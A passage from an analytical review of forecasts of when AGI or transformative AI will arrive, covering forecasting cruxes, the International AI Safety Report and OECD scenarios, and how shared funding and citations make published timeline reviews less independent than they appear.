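- it begins to transform society, with measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

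A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because a new technology can take decades to affect the economy. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole industries. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and a capable enough system might help with its own adoption.

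Under this distinction, most of the forecasts in other reviews concern capability. HLMI, Davidson's AGI and the Metaculus question are all defined by what a machine can do. Cotra's growth-based definition of transformative AI requires a change in the whole economy, so averaging a forecast of that change with the others mixes different stages. But the distinction can't explain why Metaculus users and superforecasters disagreed by decades in Todd's comparison, because both groups were forecasting a capability.

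Sarma and colleagues also misapply it when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Both survey milestones concern only what is feasible, so both belong to the first stage. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, as Qureshi suspected.

The stages suggest different times for policymakers to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before a company releases a system, since a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Governments can wait to expand retraining programmes until the effects on jobs are measurable, but they need to build those programmes years earlier.

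### Why forecasters disagree

People would still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive even if they agreed on definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They attribute this to three "cruxes", questions on which a different answer would change someone's forecast.

The main disagreement about capabilities is whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI. Those who think so point out that performance has improved predictably with computation across several orders of magnitude. Critics such as LeCun reply that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan. High-quality public text may also run out between 2026 and 2032. Some critics also argue that current systems can't make the creative leaps needed to invent better ones.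 Sarma and colleagues thought the best test would be whether training runs costing at least $10 billion produce systems that can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems.

The disagreement about diffusion is over how quickly capable AI would change the economy. In one experiment, consultants using GPT-4 did better work than those without it on tasks within its abilities, and worse work on tasks outside them. In another, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Both studies show that access to AI does not guarantee higher productivity, but they tested systems far weaker than those of late 2026.

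The disagreement about takeoff is over how fast AI would improve after matching people at key cognitive tasks. Some think that if AI can do most AI research, years of progress might take months, possibly inside a laboratory where outsiders can't see it. Others expect a continuous acceleration with visible warning signs, or a delay of a decade or more because of limits on hardware, data or ideas.

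Only the capability crux bears directly on when AGI will exist. Diffusion mostly affects when society is transformed, and takeoff mostly concerns what happens after human-level AI. An important exception is that AI able to speed up research before reaching human level would also make AGI arrive sooner.

Sarma and colleagues combine the answers into several typical positions.

| Position | Main expectation | Implied date |
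|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More computation and small improvements are enough | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Deep learning needs some targeted innovations | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptics | Capability may come early, but adoption is slow | 2040s or later, for economic transformation |

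The paper describes these positions as ideal types and includes no calculation deriving each view's dates. The table is more useful for identifying what evidence would change someone's mind than for estimating when AGI will arrive.

### A direction without a date

Sarma and colleagues endorse no date because they think the evidence can't support one. They want governments to prepare for AGI without first agreeing on its probability, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. But they also report that central estimates from several methods cluster in the 2030s, and many readers will take the 2030s as the answer.

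Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as a weak signal and the general move towards earlier dates as a strong one. These ratings can be consistent. If a method always gives dates ten years too late, its dates are wrong but the change between two of them is still informative. This reasoning holds only if the bias stays constant and the methods are independent of one another. Sarma and colleagues call the methods independent without showing that they are. They also cite support from an "independent European policy assessment", which reviewed the same evidence and which RAND itself published.

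Instead of offering a date, they recommend that planners decide in advance which developments would force them to reconsider. Examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They later warn against treating such indicators as automatic "trip wires", since AI had already passed professional exams and other remarkable thresholds without any dramatic change in policy.

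Their more practical proposal is to test the methods with tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would produce results soon enough to show who forecasts well. The 2020 Delphi participants wanted something similar, although they gave tournaments a low rating.

Sarma and colleagues write that there is "no empirical basis" for choosing between knowledge of AI and general forecasting skill when predicting AGI. But they also describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's three advisers in 2016, compared forecasts of AI's scores on standard tests. Professional superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while Metaculus users and Steinhardt did best. Machine-learning researchers also guessed too low at first but, unlike the superforecasters, improved by the second year. Short-term forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament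 showed a similar pattern. These forecasts covered only a few years and can't show who is right about 2040 or 2060, but they are a reason to give more weight to people who know the technology.

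## Summaries by governments and international bodies

The International AI Safety Report, the best-known official summary of AI research, doesn't give a date for transformative AI. It began in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired all three editions: an interim report in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second full report in February 2026. Each edition lists several speeds at which AI might progress, but only the latest describes what each would lead to by a particular year, 2030.

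### Who writes the report and who can object

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The Chair appoints the writers and has the final say on content and wording. A panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries and the United Nations comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, the Chair decides, and members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

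The text therefore doesn't need any government's approval. The UK government took inspiration for these principles from bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but here their nominees only advise, so a national veto can't explain vague wording about the pace of AI.

Other rules better explain why the report lists possible speeds of progress instead of choosing one date. The writers must present disagreements among experts objectively, and they may not recommend policies. If the Chair chose one date, he would have to overrule every expert who rejects it, whereas a list of possible speeds includes everyone's view and is still true. According to the UK government's membership page for the *International AI Safety Report*, panel members will also promote the findings in their own countries. This is another reason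 to prefer wording that most of them can defend.

Only one panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, recorded a dissent in the interim report. He found its tone excessively negative and wanted the next edition to cover human rights assessments and more of AI's effects on society. Nobody recorded an objection to the passage on the pace of progress. The panel may have found it fair, but it also left little to object to because it allowed for slow, fast and very fast progress. The contents pages of the two later editions list no section for differing views.

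The writers and advisers also disagree among themselves. The writing group for the 2026 edition included Davidson, who developed the semi-informative priors model and takes explosive growth seriously, and Sayash Kapoor, who has written sceptically about AI with Arvind Narayanan, one of the senior advisers. The three seem unlikely to agree on a median date.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft commented on the 2025 edition. OpenAI reviewers joined them for the 2026 edition. The United States had a representative on the first two panels but is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries.

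### From "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" to 2030

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Possible pace | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Slowing or plateauing, continuing, or accelerating dramatically |
| Period | "Even in the near future" | "Coming months and years" | To 2030 |
| Yearly growth in training computation | 4-fold | 4-fold | 5-fold |
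| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.5- to 3-fold | 3-fold | 2- to 6-fold |

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reported that some experts thought a slowdown was "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept the three speeds and added that the available evidence supported each of them. The interim report had said only that experts "variously" backed each one. The new claim is stronger, because it implies that someone who studied the evidence without consulting the experts would be just as uncertain. The key findings come closest to giving a date when they discuss large-scale risks, such as AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought these were decades away, while others thought AI could cause harm on that scale within a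 few years.

Neither edition defined "slowly" or "rapidly", so readers couldn't reliably check later which description had been right. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) nevertheless judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developments since January 2025 had mostly matched the rapid trajectories. They still listed a slowdown as a possibility, which is reasonable, since a year of fast progress doesn't rule one out.

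Bengio was more definite when writing alone. After the team finished the first full report on 5 December 2024, but before its publication, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3. In a signed note, Bengio called them evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He said that until recently he had thought one of the results, on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach.

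In October 2025 the International AI Safety Report team published an extra "Key Update". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up with the field. In the press release, AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio described progress over the previous nine months as rapid and consistent.

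The 2026 edition is better because it gives a year and explains what could cause each outcome. Shortages of data or energy might slow progress, and AI that speeds up AI research might accelerate it. The edition also includes probabilities from a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, progress comparable to that of 2018 to 2024 would happen within two years. Superforecasters gave 8%, which rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. These forecasts are about the speed of progress, so deriving a date for AGI from them also requires an estimate of how much more progress AGI needs.

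### The OECD's four scenarios

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, worked with Bengio and colleagues to include its four scenarios in the 2026 edition. The OECD considers all of them plausible.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Possible cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with close supervision | Existing methods reach their limits, or investment falls sharply | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
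| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and remember what matters | Larger systems bring smaller gains | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many month-long professional tasks | Growth in computation and algorithms continues | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | A remote worker that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Breakthroughs, with AI contributing more to its own development | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

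The AI in the "Progress accelerates" scenario is close to AGI, which the interim report's glossary defines as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This AI can also learn new skills and revise its own goals. By calling the scenario plausible, the OECD in effect calls AGI by 2030 plausible, but it gives no probability. The OECD expects AI in this scenario still to lag behind people at most physical work. It would therefore not meet the harder milestones in the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI and full automation of labour, and it might fail the robotics test in the Metaculus question.

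The OECD's text neither supports nor rules out a 25% chance of human-level remote workers by 2030, the figure a reader would get by giving its four scenarios equal weight. The OECD matched each historical comparison to a scenario, so the comparisons show that technologies have followed all four paths, but not how often they followed each one or which of those technologies AI most resembles.

One check on the scenario in which progress continues is a trend measured by Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every seven months. In 2025 the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of about 2.5 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. At that rate, reaching tasks that take a month, or about 160 working hours, would take six doublings (three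 and a half years) at 50% success and just over eight (nearly five years) at 80%. The scenario therefore fits the trend at both success rates, but only just at 80%. The tasks were also tidier than most real jobs, since they did not involve incomplete information or coordinating several people.

The OECD's stalling scenario, in which capabilities remain largely unchanged after 2025, is already out of date. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress could stall later, but at a higher level than the OECD described. The other three scenarios still range from a useful assistant to a substitute for most office workers.

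### Where the official figures come from

The forecasts in the International AI Safety Report rest mainly on trends in AI inputs, and many of the figures come from Epoch AI. The 2025 and 2026 editions use Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and its analysis of whether growth can continue to 2030, which Shah and colleagues also relied on. Epoch AI staff helped write all three editions, Tamay Besiroglu the first two and Anson Ho the last two. Sevilla, Roser, Sandberg and Lifland, whose forecasts or reviews appear in earlier sections, informally reviewed the 2026 edition.

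The chapters on future capabilities in the 2025 and 2026 editions quote no date for HLMI from AI Impacts' surveys and no date for AGI from Metaculus, although other reviews depend most on this evidence. The interim report's standards for sources may be part of the reason. They favour original research with explained methods, a discussion of objections and acknowledged limits, and a median from a forecasting site meets few of these criteria. Leaving out the dates avoids averaging forecasts of different events, but readers can't see how far expert and forecaster opinion has moved.

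Bengio and colleagues concluded from these trends in 2025 that training computation could probably keep growing at its current rate until about 2030, but that this growth was likely to become infeasible after the 2020s as developers ran short of data, chips, money or local electricity. If more computation is the main route to AGI, then AGI should be most likely to arrive in the years before growth slows. A forecaster who accepted this would put a lot of probability on those few years and spread the rest over a long period. Bengio and colleagues did not draw this conclusion themselves, and it would fail if AGI depends on a new idea that could come at any time.

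"Feasible" here means physically possible, not necessarily affordable. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million. The computation used grows fivefold a year, while the amount a dollar buys grows only about 1.35-fold, so the cost of a run rises about 3.7-fold a year. After four years, one run would cost about $90 billion, more than the $65 billion Meta had announced for its computing infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that investment could fall short and call this a major reason for uncertainty.

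The estimated power needed for the largest training runs in 2030 also rose, from 1–5 gigawatts in the 2025 report to 4–16 gigawatts in the 2026 report. Both editions concluded that energy would probably not stop training runs from growing before the end of the decade.

Some of the 2026 figures are inconsistent. The summary of the chapter on future capabilities gives the growth in training computation by 2030 as 125-fold, while the main text gives it as about 3,000-fold. If computation grows fivefold each year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five. Someone who used the wrong figure in a model like Cotra's could therefore be off by two years.

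Bengio and colleagues make a similar slip about algorithms. They write that if efficiency improves at the top of the estimated range, models in 2030 could match earlier ones with 10 to 100 times less computation. The top of the range is sixfold a year, or about 1,300-fold over four years. Their figure fits two- to threefold a year, near the bottom of the range. The difference matters, as Cotra's error about the same rate showed.

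These mistakes don't undermine the report's main conclusion, which only requires that a wide range of outcomes be possible. But they suggest that none of the more than 100 experts who reviewed the report checked that its figures were consistent, perhaps because no result depends on them.

The official reports add little new evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. They bring together the trends, the physical limits and the sceptical arguments, and experts from governments as different as those of China and the United Kingdom comment on the result. A minister who distrusts forecasts from technology enthusiasts may take these reports more seriously.

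National bodies can be more direct because they answer to one government. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls it plausible that current trends will lead to widely acknowledged AGI "in the coming years". Unlike the international report, which relies mostly on evidence produced by others, it draws on the institute's own tests of more than 30 AI systems. Those tests measure what systems can do now, so the claim about AGI is still a judgement.

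### The proposal for a European report

Politicians sometimes give much more specific dates than their scientific advisers. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, told a 2025 budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. Her prediction for 2026 can't be checked because "approaching human reasoning" is not a defined milestone.

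In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, written for RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) argue that Europe needs its own official assessment. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Two of them, Lucia Velasco and Maksym Andriushchenko, also worked on the International AI Safety Report.

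To reach that window, Negele and colleagues began with existing forecasts, taken mainly from Todd's comparison of five groups and Epoch AI's 2023 review. As a check on these forecasts, they then asked whether a shortage of computation, data or better algorithms would clearly prevent AGI from arriving soon, and found no such obstacle. This check is fairly weak, because the absence of a known obstacle shows that progress can continue but not that it will lead to AGI.

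The window is also earlier than much of the evidence they cite. Linear interpolation between Epoch AI's published figures puts about 17% of the probability in its judgement-based average between 2030 and 2040, with 25% before 2030 and 58% after 2040. In the model-based average, about 10% falls inside the window and more than 80% after it. Todd's newer sources support earlier dates, and Negele and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's review predates recent progress. But "plausible" can include fairly unlikely dates, and a reader could easily mistake the window for the years in which AGI will probably arrive.

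Like Sarma and colleagues, they make the outside-view models look closer to the others than they are, by placing their medians in the second half of the century "or later" instead of after 2100.

Their main recommendation is that the President of the European Commission should commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" on three questions:

- how Europe can benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign;
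- how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change;
- how it can strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity.

The proposed report would be modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. One lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing would direct a small team of experts, ideally finish within six months, and present the result to the EU's national leaders in the European Council. A single author with a mandate to propose an agenda would be free to choose the most likely scenario and recommend policies for it, which Bengio's team cannot do in the International AI Safety Report.

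That freedom has risks. A prominent author could give one uncertain view of timing a lot of political weight, and a six-month deadline leaves little time to collect new forecasts, so the team would probably start from the same surveys, forecasting sites and Epoch AI data as everyone else. However, Negele and colleagues ask the team to be explicit about uncertainty.

The larger gap is that none of the three questions is about when AGI will arrive. Some preparations, such as the ability to monitor the most advanced AI systems, make sense whenever it arrives. Others, such as a power station or chip factory that takes five years to build, raise the same problem as Ord's choice between a book and a quick project. The lead author would need probabilities for particular years to judge these, and no edition of the International AI Safety Report includes such probabilities.

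## How independent the reviews are of one another

By 2025, reviews from a careers charity, an AI company and a policy institute all treated AGI around 2030 as plausible. Their agreement would be strong evidence if the reviewers had reached that view separately, but closer to a single piece of evidence if they had all read the same few forecasts.

Reviews can depend on one another because they share funders, contributors, or forecasts and data. Having the same funders or contributors can lead reviewers to ask similar questions and trust similar sources, though they may still reach different answers. Reusing a forecast has a more direct effect, since any error in it carries over into every review that includes it.

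### What five similar forecasts are worth

Statisticians describe this kind of dependence by the correlation between forecasters' errors, *r*. At 0, one forecaster's mistake reveals nothing about another's, and at 1 they all make the same mistake. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, averaging them helps as much as averaging this many independent forecasts:

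*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five forecasts correlated at 0.6 are therefore worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5.

Each forecaster's error can be divided into a part that everyone shares, such as a wrong belief about how fast algorithms improve, and a part that is the forecaster's own. With a correlation of 0.6, the shared part makes up 60% of the variance of each error. Averaging five forecasts cuts the individual part from 40% to 8%, because separate mistakes partly cancel, but leaves the shared part unchanged. The average therefore has 68% of the variance of a single forecast, which makes the five forecasts equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones (1/0.68). If one forecast is typically 20 years off, the average of five would be about 9 years off if they were independent, but more than 16 years off if they were correlated at 0.6.

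| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasts are worth | 10 forecasts are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of AGI, and 0.6 is only an illustration. Measuring it would require comparing many forecasts with what happened, and AGI has not arrived. Agreement among the forecasts isn't enough to estimate it either, because people can name the same date by copying one another or by all being right.

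### Money from one funder

Open Philanthropy wrote two of the reviews. It also funded the organisations behind several others, and those that produced many of the forecasts the reviews used. About $150 million went to six organisations, according to Open Philanthropy's own records, Epoch AI's list of donors, and the records of Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

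| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $32,000 (2016); $100,000 (2018); $50,000 (2020); $364,893 (June 2022); $620,000 (2023); $345,000 for its expert survey | $1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | Nine, including $1.96 million (June 2022), $6.9 million (April 2023), $8.5 million (April 2025) and $22.7 million (October 2026) | $47.8 million |
| 80,000 Hours | Thirteen, from $1.1 million (2017) to $2.7 million (February 2025) | $39.4 million |
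| Metaculus | $100,000 (2019); $5.5 million (May 2022); $3 million (April 2023); $2.75 million (April 2024); $532,400 for tournaments | $11.9 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million (December 2022); $10.1 million (February 2025); $1.1 million for a panel of AI experts | $17.5 million |
| RAND | $5.5 million (April 2023); $10.5 million (October 2023); $2.5 million (April 2024); $6 million (August 2024); $2.5 million (May 2025); a further $5 million | $32 million |

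Much of this money paid for work unrelated to timelines, such as advertising for 80,000 Hours and a training programme at RAND. The payment dates are more informative than the totals, because only money that came before a review could have influenced it.

The earliest grant was the $32,000 that Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts in 2016, the same year Muehlhauser and Karnofsky drew on AI Impacts' pages. The later $345,000 directly funded a source that other reviewers use, AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Karnofsky's 2021 essay, Epoch AI's review and Todd's all take their researchers' forecast from AI Impacts' surveys.

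Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $1.96 million to Epoch AI in June 2022, seven months before Epoch AI published its review. Open Philanthropy later added $188,558 for Epoch AI's "worldview investigations" related to AI. In the review, Epoch AI's staff gave 78% of the weight among the models to two Open Philanthropy reports, on biological anchors and semi-informative priors. This doesn't show that the money affected the weights, because these were by far the most detailed models available, and a reviewer with no connection to Open Philanthropy might well have ranked them first. But a reader can't tell from the weights alone whether the staff favoured the reports for their quality or because they were familiar with their funder's work.

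Todd's review has the most links of this kind. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* dates the last of the 13 grants to February 2025, a month before Todd published. Three of the five groups he compared gave their forecasts through organisations that Open Philanthropy also supported: the researchers through AI Impacts, the Metaculus users through Metaculus, and the superforecasters through the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's main grants came after its 2022 tournament, but Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* mentions support in October 2021 for planning work by Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist.

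RAND differs because it is so large. Its *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, and all six gifts together come to less than 7% of that. They could still matter a great deal to one part of RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* reports that RAND's president allocated the $6 million gift of August 2024 to the Technology and Security Policy Center, and RAND describes the centre that published the 2026 review as building on the Policy Center's work. Sarma and colleagues state that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

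This funding pattern may be changing. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in a notice on its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Eight months later, Epoch AI's *Funders* records the $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving, nearly half of everything Epoch AI has received from it. If forecasting sites lose support while Epoch AI grows, future reviewers may depend even more on Epoch AI's data.

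### The same people in several roles

Muehlhauser links more of these works than anyone else. He helped to commission and pay for the database of predictions that AI Impacts took over, then assessed it for Open Philanthropy, whose work on AI governance he later led. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, he recommended the gifts to RAND of $10.5 million in October 2023 and $2.5 million in May 2025.

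Several forecasters also contributed to works that cite them. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, commented on the RAND review, and her personal forecast is a second entry in Epoch AI's review. Kokotajlo also commented on the RAND review, and Sarma and colleagues use *AI 2027*, the scenario he led, as their most detailed example of the view that scaling up current systems will lead to AGI. Davidson developed semi-informative priors and later joined the writing group for the official 2026 report.

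Epoch AI thanked Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on AI Impacts' surveys, and Misha Yagudin, a member of Samotsvety, for comments on its review. People behind two of the five judgement-based forecasts therefore commented on the review that ranked them. One advantage is that the person who made a forecast is the most likely to notice when a reviewer has misread it. Nothing suggests that the comments led to favourable treatment, since Epoch AI gave the AI Impacts survey the lowest weight of the five and Samotsvety's forecast the highest.

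But such readers tend to share the reviewer's assumptions. They will catch a wrong number in their own row but are less likely to ask why the table leaves out economists who expect slow growth. Sarma and colleagues reduced this problem by also asking Narayanan, who doubts that AI will transform the economy quickly.

### The chain of citations

The reviews form a chain in which each one takes up forecasts from its predecessors.

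| Review | Earlier reviews and forecasts it used |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, from 2014 | MIRI's database; published surveys |
| Muehlhauser and Karnofsky, 2016 | AI Impacts' pages; the poll of the most cited AI scientists |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI Impacts' 2016 survey; biological anchors; semi-informative priors; Muehlhauser's history of forecasts |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI Impacts' 2022 survey; biological anchors; semi-informative priors; Karnofsky's 2021 estimate; Metaculus; Samotsvety |
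| Todd, 2025 | AI Impacts' 2023 survey; Metaculus; Samotsvety; the 2022 tournament |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | AI Impacts' and Epoch AI's reviews; Cotra's personal forecast; Metaculus |
| Negele and colleagues, 2025 | Todd's and Epoch AI's reviews |
| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | AI Impacts' 2023 survey; biological anchors; Davidson's work; Todd's review; Negele and colleagues |

A review can itself become a source, as Karnofsky's did. In 2021 he read biological anchors, considered other evidence, and settled on dates slightly later than the model's. Sixteen months afterwards, Epoch AI's table listed his conclusion and the model in separate rows, although he had relied on the model.

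Biological anchors affects at least three of the ten rows in that table: its own row among the models, Karnofsky's row, and Cotra's personal forecast. Epoch AI notes that Cotra derived her forecast with the same model after changing some of the inputs. Biological anchors may also have influenced Samotsvety and the Metaculus users, since Epoch AI warns that people making judgement-based forecasts may use the models as inputs. Those two sources are also linked to each other, because Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. Together they hold 63% of the weight among the judgements.

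Epoch AI's staff seem to have noticed the connection between Cotra's two entries. Those who gave her model more weight also tended to give her personal forecast more weight, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the eight people. This doesn't measure whether the forecasts' errors are correlated, but it shows that the staff did not judge the two forecasts separately.

Reviews with separate funding can still rely on the same sources. Google DeepMind pays for its own research, and the UK government set up the International AI Safety Report. Neither needed a philanthropic grant, but both rely on Epoch AI's analysis of whether training computation can keep growing until 2030. An error in that analysis would affect both the company's research plans and the official report.

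Reviewers can avoid repeating one another's errors by going back to the original work. Muehlhauser's 2016 page has the correct dates for the poll of the most cited AI scientists. AI Impacts' table has them wrong, and a reviewer who copied it would have repeated the error.

### Removing Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Removing a single funder's forecasts and recalculating Epoch AI's averages is one way to test how much they depend on that funder. The figures below use the printed probabilities for 2050, with the remaining weights scaled up to add to one. Before any forecasts are removed, the printed probabilities give a model average of 29%, slightly above the 27% that Epoch AI obtained from its fitted curves.

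| What is removed | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Karnofsky's personal forecasts | 57% | 59% |
| Every judgement-based forecast except the survey | 57% | 40% |
| Biological anchors | 29% | 11% |
| Semi-informative priors | 29% | 36% |
| Both Open Philanthropy models | 29% | 10% |

For the judgements, removing Cotra and Karnofsky leaves Samotsvety, Metaculus and the survey, with rescaled weights of 0.563, 0.324 and 0.113. The geometric mean of odds is then:

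1.50^0.563 × 1.70^0.324 × 0.67^0.113 ≈ 1.43

Odds of 1.43 correspond to a probability of 59%. The average rises because Karnofsky's 44% was one of the two lowest figures in the group. The early date of the judgement-based average therefore doesn't come from the personal forecasts of Open Philanthropy's staff.

The model-based average is much less robust. Removing the biological anchors report lowers it to 11% (the other four models contribute 5.35 percentage points on a total weight of 0.50), so that one report accounts for most of the probability that the models assign to the first half of the century. Removing Davidson's report raises the average to 36%. Both reports came from Open Philanthropy, and their opposite effects on the average give no sign that it steered its researchers toward one date.

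These tests remove a forecast from the table but not its influence on the people who made the other forecasts. Suppose a member of Samotsvety would have given a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, then read Cotra's report and raised the figure to 60%. Deleting Cotra's and Karnofsky's rows would leave that 60% in place, so the average would still reflect Cotra's report while appearing independent of it. Influence from other work could also have lowered forecasts, since some members of Samotsvety gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors.

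The survey is the only judgement-based source whose participants had mostly not studied this literature, and by itself it gives 40%. The difference from 57% does not measure how far the reports influenced everyone else, because survey respondents also differ from the other forecasters in how long they thought about the question and how much practice they have with probabilities. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to read Cotra's report, Davidson's report or neither, and then compare the dates they predict.

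### The echo-chamber criticism

When Epoch AI published its review, one reader replied that it should account for how much the forecasts had influenced one another. The reader pointed out that Karnofsky and Cotra had influenced each other heavily through conversation, that Metaculus and Samotsvety already took biological anchors into account, and that Cotra had used her own judgement to weight the anchors in her model. The reader described a "severe echo chamber effect" and concluded that outside-view models such as semi-informative priors should get much more weight.

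The citation chain shows that the diagnosis is mostly right. Shifting weight from biological anchors to semi-informative priors makes sense as a remedy for shared inputs, since Davidson's model uses almost nothing that Cotra's does. It would not reduce the influence of Open Philanthropy, because Davidson wrote semi-informative priors there, at the same organisation as Cotra and Karnofsky. The choice between these two concerns could change the forecast substantially, since moving all of the weight would lower the model average for 2050 from 29% to 11% on the printed figures.

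*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an academic critique by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community, rooted in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. It examines web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. On this account, a person might learn about AI risk from 80,000 Hours, take a job with one of its recommended employers, and produce a forecast that 80,000 Hours later cites as expert opinion.

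This argument describes well how people enter the field, and it explains why the field has few sceptics. Someone who thinks that forecasting AGI is pointless is unlikely to spend a year building a model of it, or to find a funder who will pay for one. Published forecasts can therefore lean in one direction even if funders change nobody's mind. But a belief can spread through a close community and still be correct. The argument is a reason to treat the community's forecasts as fewer independent estimates than they appear, but not to assume that the true date is later than they predict.

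Some critics who expected AI very soon suspected a bias towards late dates. They complained that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays challenging its views on AI, all the prize money went to entries that argued for longer timelines or lower risk. The dates from this network's main model now look too late, so their suspicion looks better supported than the more common suspicion of a bias towards early dates. Both groups of critics agree that the funder's opinions affected which arguments received attention.

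Sarma and colleagues devote a section to institutional independence, but it concerns AI companies. In their main example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. In another example, Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking, different from the version it released.

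Both examples concern tests of AI, not timelines, but the first matters here because so many reviewers take data from Epoch AI. Epoch AI had accepted money from a company whose progress it was measuring, and did not fully disclose the terms at the time. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They do not ask whether forecasters, forecasting sites and reviewers should also be independent of a philanthropic funder that supports all three.

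### What counts against the criticism

Open Philanthropy sent several of its reports to outside reviewers and published responses that rejected its conclusions, including Jones's doubts about explosive growth. This suggests that it wanted more than agreement. But outside review is better at finding mistakes in an argument than at making forecasts independent. Jones examined Davidson's reasoning about growth but did not produce his own date for transformative AI that later reviews could include.

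Large surveys provide stronger evidence. Open Philanthropy helped pay for AI Impacts' survey but did not choose the 2,778 people who replied, most of whom had not studied the question closely. Their median date of 2047 was still close to Epoch AI's judgement-based average of 2045. Walsh's 2017 survey, which he ran separately from AI Impacts, is the closest thing to an outside check. The median for his AI experts was 2061, the same year that AI Impacts had found in 2016, although the questions differed and Walsh's figure was interpolated.

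A big sample does not remove dependence, though. Researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and see the same new products. If the errors of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question have a correlation of only 0.05, their answers are worth about 20 independent forecasts:

1,714 / (1 + 1,713 × 0.05) ≈ 20

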